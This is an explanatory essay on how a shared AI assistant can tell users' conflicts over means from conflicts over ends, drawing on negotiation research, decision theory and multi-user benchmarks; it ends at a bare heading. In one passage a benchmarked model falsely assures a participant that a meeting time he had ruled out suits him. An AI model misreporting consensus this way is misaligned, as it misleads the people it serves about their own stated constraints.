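# Instrumental and terminal conflicts among the users of a shared AI assistant

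## Means, ends and the users of a shared assistant

A shared assistant is one AI system that takes requests from several people, each with a claim on what it does. These users (called principals in the technical literature) sometimes ask for things that cannot all happen. They may want incompatible things for their own sake, or they may only favour incompatible means, in which case an action that nobody asked for could give each of them what they were after. If the assistant mistakes a conflict over means for a conflict over ends, it needlessly denies someone what they want. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may override a plain request while looking for a solution that does not exist.

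Ana and Ben work on the same software team and share an assistant that can publish new versions of the team's product. Ana asks it to release the new version on Friday because she needs it for a client demonstration on Saturday. Ben asks it to wait until Monday because he wants no untested code in front of paying customers over the weekend. The assistant can't follow both requests, but it could meet both needs with a private build, a copy of the new version that only Ana's client can open. Ana would have something to show on Saturday, and the paying customers would stay on the old version until Monday. A compromise on timing, such as a release on Saturday night, would meet neither need, because it would come too late for the demonstration and still put untested code in front of customers on Sunday.

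### Stated aims and underlying goals

A user's stated aim is what they ask for, in their own words. Ana's is a release on Friday. The underlying goal is what the user wants the stated aim to bring about. Ana wants a working demonstration, and Ben wants a weekend in which no paying customer encounters untested code. The private build is a joint plan, an action that meets every user's underlying goals well but may match nobody's stated aim.

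Philosophers also distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which a person wants because they lead to something else. An underlying goal can itself be instrumental. Ana presumably wants demonstrations so that the client will sign, and wants the client to sign so that the team keeps its budget, and so on until the chain ends in something like security or pride in her work. A stated aim can also be terminal, since someone who asks for a particular song may simply want to hear it. The assistant seldom needs to find a user's terminal goal. It only needs to trace the users' reasons until it finds a pair of goals that one action can meet, which takes a single step each for Ana and Ben.

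Users have an instrumental conflict when their stated aims clash but their underlying goals do not. A terminal conflict is one that remains even when the users share the same facts, know all the options and have enough resources. Ana and Ben have an instrumental conflict. If Ben had wanted the demonstration to fail out of spite, the conflict would have been terminal, and a private build would not have helped.

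### The library window

The distinction is about a century old and comes from the study of management and negotiation. In *Constructive Conflict*, a paper for a conference on personnel administration, Mary Parker Follett (1925) described sharing one of the smaller rooms of the Harvard library with a reader who wanted the window open when she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where no one was sitting. Follett had wanted the window shut only to keep the north wind from blowing on her, and the other reader wanted more air and did not mind which window it came through.

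Follett called this integration and contrasted it with two more common ways of ending a conflict: domination, in which one side wins, and compromise, in which each side gives something up. She argued that compromise does not last because people who give up part of what they want will try to get all of it later, so the same conflict returns in another form. She based this on observations of industrial and international disputes and gave no measurements.

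People can integrate two desires only once they know what those desires are, so Follett told employers to look for "the real demand as against the demand put forward". She warned that people sometimes conceal their motives on purpose and sometimes do not know them. Bargaining makes the real demand even harder to find. In a Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid workers earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could seriously expect such a rise at one go, so the employers did not learn what the workers thought they ought to have. A shared assistant that settles clashes by splitting the difference would encourage the same behaviour: if Ana expects it to pick the midpoint between two dates, she has a reason to ask for Wednesday. Follett did not think that finding the real demands would resolve every conflict, but she claimed that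 people could "often" integrate where they now compromise.

Her paper later appeared in *Dynamic Administration*, a collection that the Follett Foundation dates to 1940, seven years after her death. Roger Fisher and William Ury's 1981 negotiation handbook, *Getting to Yes*, brought the idea to a wide public. The handbook uses the library story, and *To Mary Parker Follett*, a tribute on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, argues that it draws on her work for much more than that.

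Fisher and Ury's terms are positions and interests. *Interests, positions, and conflict—Oh, my!* (2022), a primer from the University of Utah's Environmental Dispute Resolution Program, explains a position as the particular solution that a party thinks will satisfy it. The primer uses the handbook's definition of interests, "needs, desires, concerns, and fears". A position is therefore a stated aim, and an interest is an underlying goal. In the primer's example, two children each claim the whole of one piece of candy. Either child may be hungry, feel unfairly treated, or want attention. The remedy differs in each case (a proper snack, an apology, some company), but the claim is worded the same way, so nobody can infer the goal from the request.

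In the window case neither reader gave up anything, but negotiators also use "interest-based" for agreements in which people do. *What is Interest-Based Negotiation?*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, includes trade-offs in which each party yields on one issue to gain on another. Follett and the other reader also shared a room and could talk, whereas Ana and Ben may each type a message to the assistant and go to lunch, leaving only the assistant in a position to notice the private build.

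### Where several people direct one assistant

OpenAI began a pilot of group chats in ChatGPT on 13 November 2025, and a week later said it was extending them to logged-in users worldwide. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes chats for up to twenty people and suggests using them to find a restaurant that suits everyone's tastes or to design a garden with a partner or roommates. ChatGPT decides from the flow of the conversation when to answer and when to stay quiet. Each reply counts against the usage limit of the person it answers, so usage is still counted as if each request had a single user. When anyone in the chat is under 18, ChatGPT reduces sensitive content for everyone, which settles one possible conflict in advance, but the announcement gives no rule for disagreements such as where to eat. Demand for shared chats was also uncertain at the time. Axios' *ChatGPT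 slides into our group chats* (2025) reported that most users so far preferred to deal with AI one-on-one.

Workplace products followed in 2026. Claude Tag came out in June. Hale (2026), in *Bringing Claude Tag into Slack is about making AI multiplayer*, describes it as a shared instance of Anthropic's Claude that summarises chats and sets reminders in the messaging service Slack. In August Slack announced Slack Code. Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, reports that most work with coding agents had taken place between one person and one agent, where nobody else could see it. Slack Code puts agents such as Claude Code and Devin into channels where a whole team can watch, steer and review the work. ChatGPT Space followed in September. Holt (2026), in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, describes it as a shared hub for work projects and personal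 agents. A Slack Code channel is about the most natural setting for Ana and Ben's problem, because it lets two teammates send conflicting messages to one agent that can ship software.

### How present systems treat a clash

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic account of such clashes, apart from developers' own rules for how a model should read a request. It starts with how developers train language models. Training examples normally put every instruction under one "user" role, and the later stage, in which a model learns from people's comparisons of answers, usually reduces those preferences to a single score. When several people write to such a model, the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested combine their messages into one user turn with names attached.

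They then write the assistant's problem as the choice of an action *a*:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π)

Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user *i*, given that user's private context Cᵢ (background, preferences, secrets) and level of authority pᵢ. The weight wᵢ is non-negative, is set externally, and determines how much the user counts. The assistant takes the action with the largest weighted sum of utilities from F, the set of actions that a policy Π permits given the shared information C_share. The policy contains two kinds of hard rule. Precedence rules forbid satisfying a user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranking user. Access rules forbid revealing private information to anyone the policy does not authorise.

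The formula can score users by their stated aims or by their underlying goals. If Ana's utility depends on whether the software goes out on Friday, Ben's depends on whether it waits until Monday, and those are the only two actions listed, the user with the heavier weight wins. If both users are scored by their underlying goals and the private build is added to the list, no choice of weights can make that build lose, because it gives each of them everything they wanted. The hard part is knowing what to put into U and which actions to list. In research on assistance games with several users, the machine infers U from what people do. Yang and colleagues set the weights, utilities and rules by hand, and leave the general weighing of preferences to future work.

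Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three scenarios. In the instruction-following scenario, two to ten users give orders that may conflict. For instance, a chief executive wants to halt the development of new models, while an engineer wants to carry on and blog about it. The right answer depends on the company's objective and on the users' authority levels, which run from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for executives. In one part of this test, the model has to say which requests it accepts and which it refuses. Another part checks whether its response meets verifiable constraints, such as a 100-word limit, from the requests that take priority. In the access-control scenario, the model controls access to restricted information, such as a salary database, and some users fake authorisation or apply pressure. In the meeting scenario, the model has to find a time that suits every required participant.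 In half of the cases, the model is given everyone's availability at the start, and in the other half it has to ask for some of it.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. The best models chose well among conflicting requests. Gemini-3-Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 on selection, while Llama-3-8B, a small open model, scored 14.8. Nearly every model was worse at carrying out instructions when requests conflicted.

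| Model | Selection score | Execution accuracy, requests agree | Execution accuracy, requests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 83.1 | 86 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1 | 64 | 50 |

It is less clear how much of that drop comes from the conflict itself. Yang and colleagues tested four models on the conflict cases with each top-ranking user's request presented alone. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and by 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, barely changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7.1 for Claude-Sonnet-4.5. Competing users therefore do not seem to be what made the tasks hard for the last two models. Stating every user's identity and rank, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Claude-Sonnet-4.5's by 5.8.

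Some of the errors concern the difference between real and apparent conflict. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1 on selection, largely because it left out more than half of the requests it could have accepted together. Llama-3-70B made the opposite error in a scheduling case. A required participant had ruled out Wednesday at 10:30 because of system maintenance, but the model announced a consensus on that time and assured him that it worked for him as well.

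The meeting scenario comes nearest to testing elicitation, which means finding out a person's goals by asking. It was also the hardest of the three. GLM-5.3 did best, validly arranging 80.1% of meetings overall, 85.2% when it had full information and 75.0% when it had to ask. But a model only has to ask people which hours they have free. The score doesn't measure whether it finds out why someone can't make Tuesday, or whether a phone call would do instead of a meeting.

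The same limit applies more strongly to conflicting instructions, where rank and explicit rules determine the correct answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the benchmark as a test of compliance with stated policies and the hierarchy as a parameter of the test, and they add that users of a deployed system should be able to contest its decisions. Muses-Bench therefore gives no credit for finding the goals behind the requests, and it can penalise a model for doing so. Suppose Ben is a team lead (level 6), Ana is a senior designer (level 4), and the company's objective favours neither of them. The correct answer is to accept Ben's request and refuse Ana's. The selection score is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the sum of the number the model accepted and the number it should have accepted. A model that goes by rank scores 2/(1+1), or 100%. A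 model that accepts both requests because a private build would satisfy both people scores 2/(2+1), or about 67%. The answer format lists only accepted and refused requests, so the model cannot include the private build in its answer.

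## How to tell a conflict over means from a conflict over ends

Decision theory offers a way to separate what a user wants from what the user expects to bring it about. Give each user *i* a utility uᵢ(o), a number for how good each outcome *o* would be for them. Give them also beliefs pᵢ(o | a), the probability that they attach to outcome *o* if the assistant takes action *a*. The user's expected utility from an action is

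EUᵢ(a) = Σₒ pᵢ(o | a) uᵢ(o)

In these terms, a stated aim is the action the user ranks highest by expected utility among those they have thought of. Ana never thought of the private build, so she didn't rank it.

### Four sources of a clash

Two users with the same utilities, beliefs and list of actions would rank those actions identically and ask for the same thing, so a conflict requires some difference between them. A difference in belief can be enough. Suppose Ana and Ben both value a working release on Friday at 10, a release on Monday at 6 and a broken release on Friday at 0. Ana thinks the new version has a 90% chance of working, so she expects 9 from Friday and asks for it. Ben thinks the chance is 40%, so he expects 4 from Friday and asks for Monday. If a test report convinces both that the chance is 80%, Friday is worth 8 to each, and they no longer disagree because both prefer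 it to Monday.

Users with different utilities may still be satisfied by the same outcome. In the original example, Ana and Ben would both be content if the demonstration and the weekend both went well. If they clash anyway, either nobody has thought of an action that would achieve both, or no such action is possible with the time, money or equipment they have. Their utilities are opposed only if no outcome would suit them both.

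A clash can come from different beliefs, an option nobody has thought of, a scarce resource or opposed utilities. Only opposed utilities make it terminal. A dispute can have several of these causes, so it makes sense to remove them one at a time.

### An ordered test

1. Facts: give the users the same information and see what each of them now asks for.
2. Options: if they still clash, add every plan that the assistant can find.
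3. Resources: if no plan serves everyone well, imagine that there is enough of the scarce thing to go round.
4. If the users would clash even then, the conflict is terminal.

Facts come first because users can't judge a new plan reliably while they disagree about what it would do. Options come before resources because a new plan may require almost nothing, whereas the resource step is usually a thought experiment. The assistant may have no way of getting a second server, but it can still work out whether one would end the dispute.

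In the release example, the payoffs are:

| Action | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Release on Friday | 10 | 0 |
| Release on Monday | 0 | 10 |
| Private build | 9 | 9 |

Ana loses a point on the private build because her client can't yet show it to anyone else, and Ben loses one because he has to help set it up. Sharing facts changes nothing, because Ana already knows that the code is untested and Ben already knows about the demonstration. The conflict ends at the options step, when the private build is added to the list.

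A simple score records how well the best plan serves the user who does worse out of it:

S = maxₐ minᵢ EUᵢ(a) / EUᵢ*

EUᵢ* is the expected utility user *i* would get from the plan they would choose if nobody else had a say. For each plan, we calculate the share of EUᵢ* that each user gets and keep the lower of the two. The score is the highest of these lower shares across all available plans. It is 0 if the only plans are Friday and Monday, and 0.9 if the private build is also available.

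The score depends on where each user's scale starts. Here 0 means an outcome that meets none of the user's goals. If someone added 10 to all of Ben's payoffs, his ranking would stay the same, but his share under a Friday release would rise from 0 to 0.5. A plan that scores 0.5 does no more for the worse-off user than a coin toss between Friday and Monday, which would give each user an expected payoff of 5, half of their best. A plan must score above 0.5 to count as serving everyone well, but how far above is a judgement. The arithmetic doesn't work for values that people refuse to trade.

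In a variation of the example, Ana needs the team's only test server on Friday night to rehearse her demonstration, and Ben needs it for the same hours to check an urgent repair. Neither job can move to another time or share the server. Each user fully understands the other's goal and has nothing against it, but one will get 10 and the other 0. A second server would give both of them 10. This is a resource conflict, an instrumental conflict that understanding alone can't remove.

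In another version of the example, Ben wants the client deal to fail, though he may still ask for a Monday release in the same words. Ana's payoff is ten times the probability that the deal goes through, and Ben's is ten times the probability that it doesn't. The two payoffs add up to 10 whatever the assistant does, so the worse-off user can never get more than 5. If a private build gives the deal a 90% chance, Ana gets 9 and Ben gets 1. More servers, more staff or a longer list of builds would not raise that limit, because Ana and Ben want opposite outcomes for the deal.

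The score after each step separates the four cases:

| Case | Stated aims only | Same facts | More options | Enough resources | Source of the clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben disagree about how likely the release is to work | 0.67 | 1 | not needed | not needed | Beliefs |
| Ana needs a demonstration, Ben a safe weekend | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | not needed | Missing option |
| Both need the one server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Scarce resource |
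| Ben wants the deal to fail | 0 | 0 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.5 | Opposed utilities |

### Conflict strength in negotiation research

Psychologists who study bargaining have a similar measure. In a typical experiment, two people negotiate over several issues at once, and each has a private table of the points that every possible settlement would earn them. Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Conflict Strength*, proposed a coefficient for how far such a task sets the two against each other:

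conflict strength = 1 − (joint optimum − compromise) / (individual optimum − compromise)

The joint optimum is what a negotiator earns from the deal that is best for the pair. The individual optimum is what they would earn by winning on every issue, and the compromise is what they would earn by settling on the middle option every time. A coefficient of 0 means both negotiators can get everything they want, and 1 means they can do no better than the compromise.

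One of their examples is a bargain between a city planner and a property developer over six issues. Financing is worth up to 4,000 points to the planner and only 400 to the developer, and the choice of subcontractors is worth the reverse. If each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, both earn 7,900 points, compared with 4,600 if they meet in the middle on every issue. A side that won outright would earn 9,200. The coefficient is 1 minus the gain from cooperating (3,300) divided by the gain from winning outright (4,600), or .28. A second version changes the points so that the most valuable issue is one on which the two want opposite things. The best deal then earns each of them 6,200, and the coefficient rises to .65. Majer and colleagues mistakenly interpret this as competitive incentives that are 65% larger than the cooperative ones. By their formula, the gain from cooperating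 (1,600) is 65% smaller than the gain from winning outright (4,600).

In these tasks the middle option is worth half of a total victory, so the coefficient is 2(1 − S). The two versions of the planner's bargain have scores of 0.86 and 0.67. For Ana and Ben, the conversion depends on what counts as the compromise. When a task has no middle option, Majer and colleagues fill in the midpoint, which here is 5 and gives a coefficient of 0.2. But a release on Saturday night, the actual halfway date, would earn both users 0, and using it as the compromise gives a coefficient of 0.1. The score S does not depend on this choice because it does not use a compromise.

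Majer and colleagues computed the coefficient for 68 tasks from articles published between 2006 and 2021. The values ranged from .42 to 1.00, with a mean of .70, which corresponds to a score of 0.65. Experimenters chose the payoffs in these tasks, so the average reflects how they design experiments and is very weak evidence of how often real disputes leave room for a joint plan. Negotiators also found a smaller share of the available joint gain in tasks with a higher coefficient (a correlation of −.42). If that holds outside the laboratory, people are most likely to miss a joint plan when they would gain least from it.

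The coefficient applies only to two parties with mirror-image payoffs, and calculating it requires knowing those payoffs in advance. It also can't replace the test. The server case and the case in which Ben wants the deal to fail both have a coefficient of 1, but buying a server would settle only the first.

### Disagreement that facts can settle

The facts step rests on a distinction that Charles Stevenson drew in *Facts and Values* (1963). People disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true. They disagree in attitude when one is for something and the other is against it, and the two attitudes can't both be satisfied. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree in attitude. Two people who argue about whether voters will favour a tax disagree in belief, because they are arguing about the voters' attitudes and not their own. An assistant could easily mistake this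 second kind of disagreement for a clash of preferences. If Ana says that the client wants to see the live product and Ben says that the client would be happy with a recording, they seem to want different things, but an email to the client would settle the matter.

Stevenson's main example is a wage dispute. The union and the company disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. If they agree on those facts, they may also agree on a wage. But their attitudes determine which facts matter. Neither side cares what the company paid fifty years ago, because the answer would not change anyone's position. And if the company comes to favor the higher wage, the argument is over, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living. An assistant can likewise save work by checking only facts that would change somebody's request.

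Stevenson thought that two people could share all their beliefs, make no mistakes in reasoning and still disagree in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social status. He declined to guess how often this happens. He thought it useful to proceed as if agreement on the facts would bring agreement on values, since this leads people to compare their beliefs, but he saw no evidence that it would.

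Even so, a disagreement in attitude that remains after the facts step is not necessarily a terminal conflict. Ana and Ben can know everything about each other's reasons and still disagree about a Friday release until somebody suggests the private build. Finding a missing option differs from settling a disputed fact, even if the option's existence could be called a fact, because the assistant has to invent something rather than look for evidence.

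*Moral Disagreement and the “Fact/Value Entanglement”* (Faerna, 2008) sets out the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thesis that facts and values are entangled, with no sharp line between them. Ben, for example, uses "untested" both to describe the code and to condemn it. The facts step doesn't need a sharp line, though. The assistant can ask Ben whether any test result would change his mind. If one would, there is something to find out, and if none would, he is worried about something other than test results.

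### Agreement for opposed reasons

Users can want opposite things even when they make the same request. The decision theorist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both expect to win. In Mongin's own example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to sweep it away. The rest treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and no upheaval.

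The algebra is short. Take an event E and two outcomes, c and c′. Action *a* leads to c if E happens and to c′ if it doesn't, while action *b* does the reverse. For any user,

EUᵢ(a) − EUᵢ(b) = (2pᵢ(E) − 1) × (uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(c′))

A user who thinks E likely and prefers c has two positive factors and favours *a*. Another user who thinks E unlikely and prefers c′ has two negative factors, whose product is also positive, so this user favours *a* too. Their disagreement in belief cancels their disagreement in taste. Mongin showed that, in standard expected utility theory, two people who differ at all in their probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree on infinitely many choices for opposed reasons.

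Establishing the facts can start a clash between users of a shared assistant as well as end one. Suppose Ana wants a deal to succeed and thinks a live demonstration will impress the client, while Ben wants the deal to fail and thinks the demonstration will crash. Both ask for the demonstration. If the assistant then shows them both that the software is stable, Ben will change his request, revealing a terminal conflict that was there all along.

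The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, whoever decides on their behalf should prefer it too. Mongin argued that spurious unanimity gives the decider no reason to do so, because the individuals' reasons conflict, but he did not claim that the decider should do the opposite. He also distinguished the Pareto principle from the idea that a group is entitled to decide its own affairs, which he thought spurious unanimity calls into question but does not refute. An assistant is therefore well justified in following Ana and Ben's joint request because the decision is theirs to make, but much less justified in treating their agreement as proof that the plan is good for both of them.

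Two papers on machines that serve several people build the users' differences in belief into the plan instead of trying to resolve them. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) and its later version, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), examine Pareto optimal plans, which can't be changed to help one user without making another worse off. When users hold different beliefs, a machine that adds up their utilities with fixed weights, as in Yang and colleagues' formula, generally isn't Pareto optimal. A Pareto optimal machine has to judge each user's prospects by that user's own beliefs, and then shift priority towards whoever predicts events better. If Ana gave a weekend without crashes a 90% chance, Ben gave it 40%, and they began with equal weight, a weekend without crashes would move the weights to about 69% for Ana and 31% for Ben, while a crash would move them to about 14% and 86%.

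*Servant of Many Masters* compares this to settling a bet. Each user accepts the arrangement because each expects to win, which is spurious unanimity again. Someone persuaded by Mongin would share the facts where possible and keep the bet for questions that no evidence can answer in time. But shared beliefs don't solve every problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that when people hold a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one, a variant of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting their tastes, even if they all hold the same set.

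Mongin also showed that two people can agree on a probability and both make an error that a third person could detect. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks both whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew black will say even, since the other person probably drew black too. Someone who drew white will say odd. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is even.

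A shared assistant often knows things its users haven't told each other, because they talk to it separately. Suppose the new version has two safeguards. Ana tells the assistant that one has failed, Ben tells it that the other has, and each says the release is safe because one safeguard still works. To give them the same facts, the assistant has to combine what they know. Averaging their estimates would be a serious mistake, because each relies on a safeguard that the other knows has failed. If confidentiality rules prevent the assistant from passing on what Ana said, it can at least decline to treat the release's safety as established.

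### Dewey's objection

The test assumes that each user's goals stay fixed while the assistant looks for means. The American philosopher John Dewey rejected this assumption. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he described ends as foreseen consequences that people use to direct their present actions, and wrote that means and ends are "two ways of regarding the same actuality". For example, a harbour is a sailor's end until the ship arrives, and then it is where the next activity starts.

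Dewey argues that people revise their ends as they weigh the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. By the time she has worked out how to reach the lake, she no longer wants to go. But her utilities need not have changed. She already cared about avoiding injury, and she has now learned that this trip might injure her. If an outcome includes the effort and risk of reaching it, she has changed her beliefs about the outcome rather than how much she values it.

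The test is harder to apply to a man shopping for a suit. He usually puts durability and a low price ahead of style, but this suit is for job interviews, and he can't tell how much style should count until he sees the suits and thinks about how he will use them. Dewey held that people in this position create their priorities as they choose, but he conceded that deliberation has to stop somewhere, at "the brute act of holding something dear". The assistant can fill in the payoffs from whatever a user holds dear at the moment of decision. It should therefore describe the private build to Ana, including its drawbacks, and then ask how she feels about it, rather than infer a payoff of 9 from what she wanted the day before. If seeing the plan changes what she cares about, the assistant has to restart the test with the new payoffs.

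Dewey also pointed out that people can come to value a means for itself. Stevenson, in his essay on Dewey, describes a Mr Smith who makes a wooden box in order to post something fragile. If Smith is a keen amateur carpenter, he may also want the box partly for its own sake. On Stevenson's reading, Dewey thought that people hardly ever want anything wholly for its own sake, but want a great many things partly for their own sake. If so, we can't sort goals cleanly into instrumental and terminal ones.

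The test doesn't require that sorting, because a payoff can include the value of the means. Suppose 4 of Ana's 10 points come from her pride in a public launch and the other 6 from the demonstration. The private build then gives her at most 6, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The score is lower because her conflict with Ben is only partly over means. An assistant that learned one overall reward from her past choices would have trouble detecting this, since such rewards mix means with ends.

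### How far up to look

The most awkward problem is deciding how broadly to describe each user's goal. Nearly everyone wants something like a good life. If the assistant describes goals that broadly, even the Ben who wants the deal to fail has only an instrumental conflict with Ana, because in principle both of them could live well. The assistant would then never find a terminal conflict, and it would have an excuse to override almost any request. Describing goals too narrowly leads to the opposite mistake. "Release on Friday" and "release on Monday" exclude each other, so every clash seems terminal if the assistant looks only at the wording.

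Published measures of conflict have the same problem. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scores a group by the probability that two members picked at random hold incompatible goals. The analyst has to decide how incompatible any two goals are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana and Ben's misalignment is 1 if the analyst writes down their goals as two release dates, but close to 0 if the analyst writes them down as a good demonstration and a safe weekend, although nothing about the two people has changed.

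Stevenson gave a reason not to trace a conflict back to very abstract ends. He thought an end such as the greatest happiness of the greatest number is so vast and remote that people are likely to get lost working out the means to it, so he preferred to argue about "middle-sized" questions such as how to educate children. He was writing about moral theory and gave no rule for deciding which questions are middle-sized. A rule that fits the expected utility model is that a goal is too abstract if nobody can use it to rank the plans being considered. Ana can use "a working demonstration on Saturday" to rank Friday, Monday and the private build, but she can't use "a good life", so only the first goal can supply a payoff.

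A goal that passes this check must also be the user's real reason for the request. To find out, the assistant can ask whether the user would drop the request if something else met the goal. Ana would stop caring about Friday once her client had a working build. Suppose the assistant guesses that Ben really wants recognition, and his manager promotes him. If he then stops caring whether the deal fails, its failure was only a means. If he still hopes the deal collapses, the promotion was only compensation, and the conflict is as terminal as before. This test relies on users knowing their own minds and answering honestly, and Follett had already warned that they may not.

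The resource step needs a limit of the same kind. "Enough resources" has to mean more of whatever the users are competing for, such as a second server, with their goals unchanged. Some things can't be multiplied this way. If Ana and Ben each want to be the only person credited with the release, crediting both gives neither of them what they want, because each also wants the other to go uncredited.

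## Evidence from negotiation, mediation and policy disputes

An assistant that runs the four-step test on every clash will take up a good deal of its users' time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many clashes are about means rather than ends. Muses-Bench can't be used to estimate that number, because Yang and colleagues wrote its conflicts themselves. The evidence in this section comes from disputes between people and from one experiment in which AI agents bargained with each other, not from counts of clashes among users of a shared assistant or household device. The people in these disputes often have more at stake than Ana and Ben, and more reason to hide what they want.

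### Shared interests that negotiators miss

Psychologists have mostly studied the narrower question of whether two people who want the same thing notice that they do. They take a bargaining task of the kind that the conflict strength coefficient measures and include a compatible issue, on which both sides earn most from the same option. In an example from Majer and colleagues, a city planner and a developer have two such issues, besides the ones they can trade. Each earns 2,400 points if the project includes 12,000 feet of retail space, and 600 if a man named Mayer is the inspector. A planner who assumes that the developer wants less retail space may offer to split the difference at 6,000 feet, which gives each of them 1,200 points. If they settle both compatible issues at the midpoint, each side loses 1,500 points that it could have earned without giving anything up. That is nearly half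 of the 3,300 points that separate the best joint deal from the midpoint deal.

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies in which most negotiators started out expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Negotiators learned most of what they did about the other side within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more. But a "substantial number" never realised that they and the other side agreed completely on an issue, and they settled for less than both could have had. The paper calls this the incompatibility error. It appears to be unrelated to the fixed-sum error, in which people assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose, so someone who has learned to look for trades may still overlook an issue on which both sides already agree.

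Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on agreements that leave both people worse off than another readily available solution would. In Follett's library, a half-open window would have been such an agreement, because it would have let in some of the north wind and only some of the air. Thompson and Hrebec attribute these agreements to faulty beliefs about what the other person wants, but they also report that people sometimes settle for less even when they know that their interests are compatible. So telling Ana and Ben that their goals don't conflict may not be enough, and the assistant may have to offer them the private build.

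A recent experiment with AI agents gives a precise miss rate. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 40 scenarios, each a job offer or supplier contract with five issues and five possible settlements for each issue. Two of the issues matter more to one side than to the other, so the agents can trade them. On the third issue the two sides want opposite things equally strongly, on the fourth they want the same thing, and the fifth hardly matters to either. Each scenario has 5⁵, or 3,125, possible packages, few enough for Li and colleagues to score every one and calculate exactly how much value each pair of agents missed. They also set a minimum for each side, 30% of the most it could earn, below which it should walk away.

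Agents from two families of language models negotiated in 160 pairs. They reached agreement 96.2% of the time, after about six turns on average, and their transcripts read like competent negotiations. But they missed the compatible issue in 76.6% of their deals, which means that they settled it at some level other than the one both sides liked best. Li and colleagues compared the deals with what a pair would get, on average, from a package drawn at random from those that both sides would accept:

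| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| No other package is better for one side without being worse for the other | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of the available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Compatible issue settled at the level best for both | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents lost slightly less joint value than a random package would, but they did no better than chance at finding the interest they shared. Lying doesn't explain much of the lost value. Li and colleagues told some agents to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed others to misrepresent them. The honest pairs lost 19.5% of the joint value and the others lost 21.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

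Li and colleagues then gave models the fixed transcripts and asked them to infer what each negotiator had wanted. Models that had taken part in the negotiations identified the compatible issue 36.9% of the time, and models acting as uninvolved analysts did so 35.0% of the time. The analyst also read the same transcript with different private points of its own. It named a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its points matched that negotiator's priorities and 51.6% of the time when the two were opposed, so some of its apparent understanding came from projecting its own priorities onto the negotiator. The models' stated confidence did not help identify errors, averaging 0.537 when they had the top priority right and 0.520 when they had it wrong.

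Human outsiders do better than this comparison suggests. *They saw a negotiation* (Thompson, 1995) reports experiments in which observers who favoured neither side were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests. Holding observers accountable for their judgements made the neutral ones more accurate and those who had taken a side less accurate. A shared assistant has no release date of its own to defend, so it should be in the neutral observer's position. The analysts in Li and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from being outsiders, but they had to work from a finished transcript, whereas a shared assistant can ask Ana and Ben questions.

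Knowing each other well does not reliably help people either, which matters for an assistant that serves a family or a close team. Thompson and DeHarpport studied pairs of friends and compared them on communal orientation, roughly how far a person feels responsible for other people's needs. Friends who were similar in communal orientation and saw the task as a problem to solve were the most likely to use their shared interests. Friends who differed in it were much worse at identifying compatible issues. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that teams discovered compatible interests more often than lone negotiators did, but that teams of friends judged the other side less accurately than teams of non-friends.

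Experimenters chose the payoffs here too, so these studies can't show how common compatible interests are. A miss rate such as 76.6% is the chance that a pair overlooks a shared interest, given that there is one. The assistant needs the chance that there is one, given that its users are in conflict. Suppose that a share *c* of all potential clashes have a solution that suits everyone, that people overlook it with probability *m*, and that they settle the matter themselves whenever they see it. The assistant then meets only the clashes that remain, and the share of those that have such a solution is

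cm / (cm + 1 − c)

With a miss rate (*m*) of 0.766, the result is 8% if *c* is 10%, 43% if *c* is 50%, and 87% if *c* is 90%, so knowing the miss rate alone barely narrows the range of possible results.

### How New Jersey lawyers settle cases

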